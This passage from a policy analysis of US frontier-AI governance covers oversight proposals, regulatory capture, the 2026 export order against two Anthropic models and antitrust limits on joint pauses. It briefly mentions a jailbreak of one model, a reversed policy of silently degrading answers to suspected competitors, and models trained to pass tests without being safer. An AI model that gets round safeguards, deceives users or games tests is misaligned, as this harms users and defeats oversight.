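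Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more definite about the need for such a power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft and says the authorities should block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. He would limit the power to the four risks and guard against political favouritism. He says tougher measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

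OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. CAISI could recommend changes but could not veto a release. The developer would make the decision and publish its response to the findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's similarly titled commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, treats this as a sharp difference from Anthropic's proposal.

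If CAISI ran out of time to test a model because it lacked staff or computers, OpenAI's plan would let the developer release the model without penalty. Underfunding the evaluator would therefore expose the public to untested models, whereas under a licensing system a shortage of inspectors keeps developers waiting.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes the design with the strongest public powers. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the government would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework, and later standards could never reduce the public's margin of safety. Federal examiners, working much like the Federal Reserve's permanent supervisors at the largest banks, would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might eventually help check compliance, but the government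 would always judge the frameworks itself.

In an emergency, ARI's plan would let senior officials immediately halt the development, internal use or release of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The plan is the only one of the three that clearly includes a power to stop a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | ARI |
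|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models trained with over 10²⁵ calculations, plus either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Those with the most capable models; no figure given | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, plus $100 million in yearly training costs |
| Main judge of safety | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a public agency | CAISI before release; private auditors every year | Government examiners, perhaps later with private help |
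| Power to stop a release | Yes, but possibly only through a court | No | Yes, subject to quick court review |
| State laws | Stay in place unless federal law is at least as strong | Give way on the same risks | May go beyond the federal minimum |

ARI also says the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, American developers face a veto without the published standards and court review that ARI proposes. Such a veto limits developers' power over risk but gives officials a power that nobody can easily challenge. It would fail Pettit's test, because a company whose release was blocked could not tell whether the same rule would have stopped its rivals.

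### The FRONTIER Act and the choice of whom to regulate

Some members of Congress have tried to turn similar ideas into law. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte followed it on 23 July with a bill that would set developers' duties according to their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

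Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer is one that has trained a frontier model, earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also face an assessment by a government-licensed verification organisation.

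The assessor would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This standard allows more danger when the benefits are greater. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $50 billion, so the model would pass.

Most of these designs use the computing power spent on training as one criterion for whom to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think computing power is a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models and almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Training computation is also hard to define. For example, a regulator would have to decide whether to count failed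 training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data.

They would regulate companies instead, perhaps any that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of management can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Even without releasing a model, a developer could let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. Rules for companies could address both problems and also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which would limit its power over both risk and the pace of development.

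Ball and Ramakrishnan list possible duties ranging from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants undergo, but they do not say how strict the duties should be. A high spending threshold would spare start-ups, which they argue would reduce regulation's tendency to concentrate the market. This supports part of the argument that accountability can reconcile anti-monopoly and safety aims, because the threshold would put heavy duties on a few companies without limiting how many companies there are.

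A company spending $900 million a year would owe none of these duties under Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. They accept that this would be inadequate if models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer. Since open-weight models trail the best ones by only months, heavy oversight of a few leaders might protect the public only briefly before models outside that oversight posed the same danger.

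### A dispute over access

Public-utility law requires a company to serve everyone, while safety may mean refusing some customers. These duties can coexist in principle. A railway that must carry all freight can still refuse badly packed explosives, because the rule is public and applies to every shipper. In AI, it is harder to distinguish dangerous customers from unwelcome competitors.

A dispute in June 2026 shows the difficulty. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, describes a policy that let Anthropic silently degrade its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. He writes that many researchers objected because the company was altering answers without telling users. Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks the company's main fault was that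 it "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

Safety is a legitimate reason to limit this kind of use. Distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, can cheaply copy many of the existing model's abilities. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons. But distillation also lets competitors catch up, so restricting it protects the leading developer's profits. An outsider who sees only the restriction cannot tell whether safety or profit motivated it.

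An equal-access rule with no exceptions would have banned the policy, along with some restrictions that most people would want, such as giving defenders first access to a model that finds software flaws. But a rule that let developers refuse anyone they considered unsafe would allow them to exclude rivals. A workable rule would have to let a regulator decide the exceptions, based on what a customer could do with the model rather than the customer's line of business.

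One way to test whether a restriction serves safety is to compare how it treats two customers who create the same danger. Suppose a bank distils a model to build a private assistant, and a start-up distils it in the same way to build a product for sale. If both copies would have the same abilities and security, a safety rule should treat the two customers alike. A developer that degraded only the start-up's answers would be protecting its market. But if the start-up planned to publish its weights, the danger would be different, and the rule could treat the start-up differently.

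The secrecy was a separate problem. In Pettit's theory, deceiving someone about their options is a form of interference, and users cannot complain about a deception they do not know about. An open refusal would have let users ask for reasons or go elsewhere. Silent degradation could also mislead safety researchers, who might mistake the weakened answers for the model's real ability.

Such decisions would be more serious if there were only a few developers. Anthropic's framework calls for channels for covered developers to report distillation attacks to the government and one another. That could help them stop a thief who moves from one company to the next. But if four developers controlled the frontier and shared their suspicions, a start-up wrongly accused by one might lose access to all four. It would need a quick appeal to someone outside the industry.

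Konwinski instead wants public money, philanthropy and companies to pay for a shared research centre with frontier-scale computing power, so that scientists can work there without a private company's permission. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make weapons, but argues that safety comes from many people finding mistakes. His proposal would reduce developers' power over access without forcing them to serve everyone, though the centre would also have to decide whom to admit.

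### Public control from inside the company

Directors of a regulated company can still pursue profit wherever the rules allow. *First, Do No Harm*, the AI platform of Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed's 2026 US Senate campaign, complains that a handful of laboratories answer only to their "billionaire investors". It proposes making every frontier developer a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter obliges its directors to weigh the public interest against profit. The public would also appoint or elect just over half of each board.

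The charter would change little by itself. Anthropic is already a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's main business became one in 2025. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit. A person harmed by a model could not use the charter to demand an explanation. El-Sayed would add "First, do no harm" as an operating standard, but someone would still need the power to enforce it.

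Public directors would have much more effect. Five of them on a board of nine could delay a release, lower a price, open a model to researchers or end the company's political donations. They could limit all the developer's main powers, including power over the pace of development, which outside regulators find hard to control. They could also act before a decision and see internal documents that an inspector might not know to ask for.

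El-Sayed's platform cites two precedents for the idea: Norway's seats on the board of the energy company Equinor and the public-interest directors of the Federal Reserve. Narechania and Sitaraman describe an older precedent from the early nineteenth century, when American legislatures granted monopolies to turnpikes, canals and banks but restricted shareholders' voting rights so that large investors could not outvote the merchants and farmers who used the service. The companies worked partly like consumer cooperatives and had less reason to overcharge.

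Narechania and Sitaraman suggest similar cooperatives for AI, in which users might govern a foundation model or earn a stake by contributing data. This would make a developer accountable to its customers. People outside the cooperative would have no vote, even if a dangerous model put them at risk.

State control has a different weakness, since a president who appointed the majority on every board could direct the whole frontier. Four developers with equal market shares would score 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, but 10,000 if an analyst counted them as a single company because one official controlled them all. Separate elections or several appointing bodies would reduce that danger, but the directors might then disagree about what the public wanted.

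El-Sayed also supports Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to transfer half the equity of the largest AI companies to a public fund, and would pay every American a yearly dividend from it. That would spread the profits, but it would also give voters a financial interest in fast growth. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each earn $100 billion a year. Half of the combined $400 billion, shared among about 340 million Americans, is roughly $590 each. The elected directors would know, when deciding on a safety pause, that stopping the profits for a year would cost a family of four more than $2,300.

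El-Sayed wants public control in addition to breaking up companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to give up controlling interests in frontier AI, and developers would have to operate independently of them. He also wants an agency to test models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. His platform sets no target for the number of developers. It supports the claim that unaccountable power is a large part of the problem, but El-Sayed also treats ownership links between companies as a problem that oversight would not remove.

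### Political influence and the pace of development

The federal safety proposals do little about political influence. ARI would restrict staff moves between developers, examiners and private verifiers, and El-Sayed would bar public directors from later working for large technology companies. These rules would make it harder to reward a friendly official with a job, but developers could still lobby and pay for political advertisements.

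Roosevelt thought supervision could not work without a ban on corporate political spending. Congress could not easily pass one now, because the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that companies have a constitutional right to spend money independently on elections. Utility regulators more modestly stop companies from charging customers for lobbying, which leaves the owners to pay for it. Owners with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake might still think it a good investment.

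The proposed duties also largely don't cover the pace of development. OpenAI writes that democratic processes should decide it, not any single laboratory or company. It is particularly concerned about AI that helps to build better AI, and wants CAISI to measure progress towards it. ARI would require developers to report every quarter how far they have automated their own research, including the share of computing power used without human direction, and to report any major change within four business days.

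Officials would learn from these reports how fast AI was advancing, but only some of the proposals would let anyone slow it. ARI's emergency orders could halt development when severe harm was imminent. El-Sayed wants a treaty that could pause dangerous projects above a set level of computing power, and he would put AI that builds other AI through the same safety review as the models it produces. Under OpenAI's plan, officials who saw progress becoming dangerously fast would have to ask Congress for the power to slow it.

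## Whether regulators can hold a few powerful firms to account

A power to stop a dangerous model protects the public only if officials can recognise the danger and are willing to act on it. Premise 4 is that public institutions can do this with a few powerful developers. The main reason to doubt it is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. In the best-known version of this idea, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out.

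### How capture happens

Companies can usually capture a regulator without bribing anyone. They can weaken it by lobbying the legislators who write its rules and set its budget. If the regulator can't run its own tests, it has to rely on what the companies tell it. Staff also move between the regulator and the industry. An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to be lenient, and one who used to work there may share its assumptions. But a regulator that refused to hire from the industry might find nobody who understood the technology.

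Officials may also spare a company because the country depends on it. In 2013 Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the economy. A government that ran its hospitals and tax offices on one developer's model would have similar difficulty punishing that developer.

Having few firms makes oversight easier in some ways, because inspectors can learn each company thoroughly and compare their explanations. But a small number of firms can also organise more easily, as Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a weaker safety rule would be worth $100 million to an industry of equal firms, and the lobbying campaign to get it would cost $10 million. If there are four firms, each gains $25 million and would pay for the whole campaign alone. If there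 are forty, each gains $2.5 million and would rather let someone else pay.

Large groups can overcome this problem by forming associations. Doctors and barbers number in the thousands, yet many American states let them sit on the boards that decide who may practise. Members of a small group can also disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI published different plans for federal oversight in June 2026, and only Anthropic's included a power to block releases. A regulator can use such disagreements, since each company has a reason to point out the weaknesses in its rival's plan.

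### Electricity prices with and without commissions

Stigler had earlier tried to measure what regulation achieves. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American states set up commissions to control electricity companies. In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), Stigler and Claire Friedland compared prices in states with and without commissions in four years between 1912 and 1937. They estimated an equation of this form:

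log p = a + b log U + c log F + dH + e log Y + fR

Here p is the average price of a unit of electricity, U is the state's urban population, F is the price of fuel, H is the share of power from dams, and Y is income per person. R is 1 if the state had a commission and 0 if not, so f measures the difference in price between states with and without a commission, after accounting for the other factors.

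Stigler and Friedland could not reliably distinguish the effect of regulation on electricity prices from zero. They suggested that electricity companies had little monopoly power to begin with, because customers could use other fuels or generate their own power, and that a regulatory commission could not control the details of how a company ran its business.

Later researchers questioned the comparison. George Priest pointed out in 1993 that cities had regulated electricity companies through their franchise contracts long before the states did. The states without commissions were therefore not really unregulated, and Stigler and Friedland may have compared two kinds of regulation. The small number of states also makes small effects hard to detect. If commissions lowered prices by 5 per cent but the estimate could be wrong by 10 per cent in either direction, researchers could not distinguish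 the effect from zero.

Gregg Jarrell's findings in *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978) were worse for regulators. He found that states that created commissions early had lower prices and profits beforehand than other states, and that both rose afterward. This fits Stigler's theory that companies wanted regulation to protect them from competition. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, publicly asked for state regulation in 1898 in return for exclusive franchises.

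These studies concern prices, so they provide little evidence about whether a regulator can prevent accidents. Jarrell's result is the more troubling of the two for the argument that accountability can reconcile anti-monopoly and safety aims, because a safety licence could give frontier developers the protection from competition that Insull wanted.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two companies dominate the world market for large airliners, and Boeing is the only American one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft designs, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By the time it approved the 737 MAX in 2017, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did this checking, and an FAA office of about 40 people oversaw them.

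Boeing had designed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model. It added software, known as MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing raised the most the software could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA engineers responsible for the software's safety did not receive an updated assessment. A bad sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

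The final report of a US House of Representatives committee, published in 2020, describes most of the routes to capture. FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing also withheld information. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA about the software.

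After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the plane only after the second crash, when China and many other countries had already done so. Foreign regulators provided a second check that the American system lacked.

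Delegation did not always fail. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and many of their aircraft were approved under a similar system. Delegation was most dangerous when a manufacturer was under commercial pressure, understood its design much better than the regulator did, and could decide what the regulator saw. Frontier developers are often in that position.

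### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power is a better precedent for premise 4. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by stationing its own inspectors permanently at every nuclear plant. The companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts from across the industry to examine and grade each plant. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

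The typical American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to none by around 2000. Reactors also became more reliable, with annual output rising from less than 60 per cent of the maximum to about 90 per cent. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979. Better technology and longer experience surely contributed, so oversight doesn't explain all of the improvement, but strict oversight and a profitable industry can evidently coexist.

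The political scientist Joseph Rees called nuclear power companies *Hostages of Each Other* in the title of his 1994 book, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to correct careless competitors. Frontier developers may partly share this interest, since a catastrophe caused by one model could lead governments to restrict them all. But a developer may also gain a lead over its rivals by cutting corners, which a power station usually cannot do.

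The NRC has also given in to commercial pressure. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and considered ordering it to close by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner layer to contain the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the cost to the owner.

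The improvements were expensive. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared American reactors completed before the accident with those under construction at the time. The typical reactor in the later group cost 2.8 times as much and took 2.2 times as long to build. Costs were already rising before 1979, and poor management and high interest rates contributed to the increase. Still, similar cost increases in AI would push smaller developers out of the market, even if anyone could legally apply for a licence.

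The nuclear industry's safety record is evidence for well-funded inspectors with permanent access. It doesn't show that good oversight requires having only a few owners, because the industry had dozens in 1979. The NRC spends more than $900 million a year and oversees 94 reactors, or nearly $10 million for each, although part of the money goes to other work, such as regulating nuclear waste. Reactors also change slowly, whereas an AI developer can replace its best model within months, so an AI inspector's knowledge would go out of date much sooner.

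### Who understands the technology

AI regulators begin with less knowledge than the NRC had. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by the academic computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez (June 2026), argues that regulation will fail if expertise stays inside the laboratories that build frontier models. Policymakers then have to take advice from the companies they want to regulate. The companies may be sincere about safety, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a rule the companies recommend is necessary or merely bad for their competitors.

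External testing doesn't fully solve this problem. According to Asawa and Gonzalez, developers still decide which outsiders may examine a model and when, what they may study, and how much they may publish. A tester who needs a developer's permission has a reason to avoid offending that developer.

Asawa and Gonzalez want new non-profit institutions that would work at the frontier of AI research and train both researchers and policymakers. Trusted researchers could study a model's internal workings under secure conditions, without its owner having to publish the weights. Medicine offers a partial precedent, because drug companies develop treatments but regulators, advisory bodies and outside scientists help to judge them. Asawa and Gonzalez therefore reject the choice between trusting a few companies and releasing every model.

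Funding is the plan's weak point. Asawa and Gonzalez suggest that governments, philanthropists and industry partners fund the institutions permanently. They acknowledge that some frontier developers began with similar public aims and changed when they needed more capital. An institution that relied on developers for donations or computing power would be vulnerable to the same pressure as other testers. A compulsory levy would be safer, since a company could not withhold the money after a bad report. The NRC already recovers most of its budget through compulsory fees on the companies it regulates.

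Their strongest claim, that regulation *will* fail without outside expertise, goes further than the evidence. Officials could enforce a rule against selling a model that has failed a simple test without knowing how to build a model. But they would need expertise to design the test, and to notice when a developer had trained its model to pass without making it safer.

### The federal testing body

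The United States already has a public body for testing frontier models. It was called CAISI until autumn 2026, when the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its capacity would largely determine whether OpenAI's plan for mandatory testing worked. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that if developers may proceed when the tester runs out of time, a testing requirement binds them only as far as the tester can keep up.

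The Institute for Security and Technology also warns against abolishing state laws before the federal system works, because companies might then face neither state nor federal oversight. Nobody has agreed on how to measure some of the most serious risks, such as loss of control, and defining them could take years. Four years after Congress required companies to report critical cyber incidents, officials still had not settled on a definition of such an incident. But the Institute notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This is some of the clearest support for the view that fewer developers are easier to oversee.

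The testing body has very little money for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a republished Associated Press story from 8 November. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the body's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including a temporary loan. It also estimated what the body would need to carry out the tasks the Trump administration has given it.

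| Budget for the federal testing body | Per year |
|---|---|
| Regular funding reported in November 2026 | $10 million |
| Institute for Progress's estimate for a limited version | $26 million |
| The administration's request for the 2027 budget year | $28 million |
| Institute for Progress's estimate for a fully equipped version | $84 million |
| Same share of government spending as in Britain | $850 million |

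*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by officials of the testing body's parent agency, gives the figure for the administration's request. Even that amount is a third of what the think tank estimates a fully equipped body would need. The Institute for Progress assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people if the body spent nothing on computing, and they would have to examine both foreign and American models.

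Besides its money problems, the body has had unstable leadership. In April, the Commerce Department's first choice for director was Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it dropped him within days. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP*, for the Daily Signal, that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. In November the body still had no permanent leader. This instability makes it harder to build the experience a regulator needs and to recruit people who could earn far more at a developer.

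The body has also stopped publishing reports on its model reviews. Officials ordered the pause while they carried out a presidential order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal story. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned in October to move three of the body's senior officials to the White House. By November its staff were informally reporting to a White House office. According to ABC News, critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the body more attention and money.

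In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but did not explain how the government would monitor it. The pact gives companies even more freedom than Boeing had, because the FAA at least had a legal duty to approve each aircraft. On present evidence, the United States does not meet the requirements of premise 4. This could change quickly, since $84 million is a small sum for a government and for the companies that would pay a levy.

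### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government with a weak testing body can still exert strong control over AI companies. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models: Claude Fable 5, which was available to the public, and Mythos 5, a more capable system for cybersecurity work. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

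The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice, effective immediately, that a company needs a licence for certain exports. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied its order to foreigners from every country. It also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

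The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question never sees the model's weights or code, and in 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology was not a release. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distilling it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules on release already exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it.

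In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the order's legal basis at least plausible, since export rules might cover dangerous information in a model's answers. He noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the danger was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, but said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix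 the problem or withdraw the model.

The warning came from an Amazon researcher, and the company's chief executive passed it to the administration (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Officials thus depended on one large company for information about another. Amazon also invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that political officials discussed the response first, and that the head of the testing body held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

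The department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, help write standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

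### Accountable control or discretion

The order proves that a government can stop a frontier developer against its will within hours. This partly answers Wilson's fear that the trusts had become too strong to govern, but accountable control also requires rules that bind the officials.

| Test of accountable control | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can officials stop a dangerous model quickly? | Yes, within hours |
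| Did they apply a published safety standard? | No |
| Did they explain the danger? | Not in the letter; Sacks later gave an account in public |
| Did they treat similar models alike? | Doubtful; they reportedly planned no such controls on comparable models |
| Did an independent body review the order? | Not beforehand; a customer sued on 23 June |
| Was there a set way to end it? | No; the company negotiated |

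By these tests, the order was mostly an exercise of discretionary power. Officials may have been right about the danger, and an emergency can justify acting before explaining fully. Secrecy may also be reasonable while attackers can still exploit a flaw. But officials needed neither a standard nor a court's approval to keep the order in force for 18 days. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an emergency order would have lapsed on 15 June unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

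The lack of equal treatment is especially serious by Pettit's standard, because Anthropic had reason to doubt that the same rules would have stopped its rivals. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and suggests that the department could end the speculation by publishing the threat, the steps needed to remove it and the likelihood that other models were vulnerable.

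Competition made the order less disruptive. Customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to OpenAI. If one developer had supplied every frontier model, the same order would have cut the whole country off from them, and officials might have hesitated to issue it. Officials were still sensitive to economic harm. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Transformer reports that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

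The public still could not judge the settlement for itself. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said the testing body's researchers had examined the company's old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". But officials had told the testing body to stop publishing its reviews, so the public had to learn the regulator's opinion from Anthropic, the company under review.

### When officials and developers combine

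Regulatory capture, in which companies control officials, can occur together with arbitrary government, in which officials control companies. A government could protect a few developers from new competitors, and in return the developers could help it watch its critics or influence what their models tell voters. Both sides would gain, so neither would have much reason to expose the arrangement.

Legitimate oversight would use some of the same means. Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity, and its reports could help police catch someone planning a cyberattack. A government that defined malicious activity broadly could use the same reports to learn what journalists or opponents were asking. Reddie observes that rules about the use of AI require companies to monitor users and judge their intentions, which makes the companies gatekeepers.

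Whether having more developers protects people from government abuse depends on how many companies the government needs. Suppose each developer has an independent 30 per cent chance of agreeing to an abusive request. If the government needs only one willing company, for example to build a surveillance system, its chance of finding one rises from 30 per cent with a single developer to 76 per cent with four. If it needs all four to cooperate, for example to keep a subject out of all the leading models, its chance falls to less than 1 per cent. Having several developers therefore protects people better against censorship than against surveillance. For protection against surveillance, people need laws that bind both the companies and the state.

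Most of the proposed safeguards would limit officials' discretion. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for restricting models, and Amodei calls for protection against political favouritism. Asawa and Gonzalez would add independent experts who could contradict both the companies and the government. The institutions they propose would be most useful if they could publish findings without either side's permission, apart from details that would help an attacker.

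Congress could also put the testing body under a board with fixed terms and members from both parties, as it did with the NRC. That would offer more protection than the present arrangement, in which the staff answer informally to the White House, but a president who can remove board members can still influence their decisions. In June 2025, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson before his term ended. Courts and Congress would therefore have to be able to examine the evidence behind an order themselves.

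## A test case: the 2026 dispute over antitrust and safety talks

Developers could also agree to slow down, with a public body supervising the agreement. In 2026 several of them wanted legal protection for doing this. The number of developers would stay the same, but they would give up some of the competition that benefits their customers, so the dispute is a good test of whether supervision can replace competition.

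In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier AI development. The company expected to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but saw little use in pausing alone because another company would take the lead. Nicholas Felstead replied in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a joint pause. Felstead, a legal researcher, supports safety cooperation and wants the law to allow it.

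### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But a few kinds, including price-fixing and normally agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between rivals to stop developing and releasing products.

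Even under the rule of reason, safety may be no defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. A developer that defended a pause by saying competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

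Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers. He also thinks the legal risk depends on how binding a pause is. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and rivals should pause similar work until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no company can rely on the others to stop. If the companies sign a contract to stop, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output.

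In a version between these two, each company contracts separately with an auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Firm commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months. Their loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. A cautious legal department might refuse to take that risk even if it expected to win.

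Felstead suggested several remedies in an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already lets courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss, or $240 million in the example. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He does not want a general exemption, and he warns that companies could use a badly designed one as cover for ordinary collusion.

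### The Banks-Schiff bill

Some members of Congress wanted to go further. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

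The Banks-Schiff bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and assistance on six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile countries, help with building weapons, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce those risks. Before such a delay, they would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing of the risk and the planned restriction.

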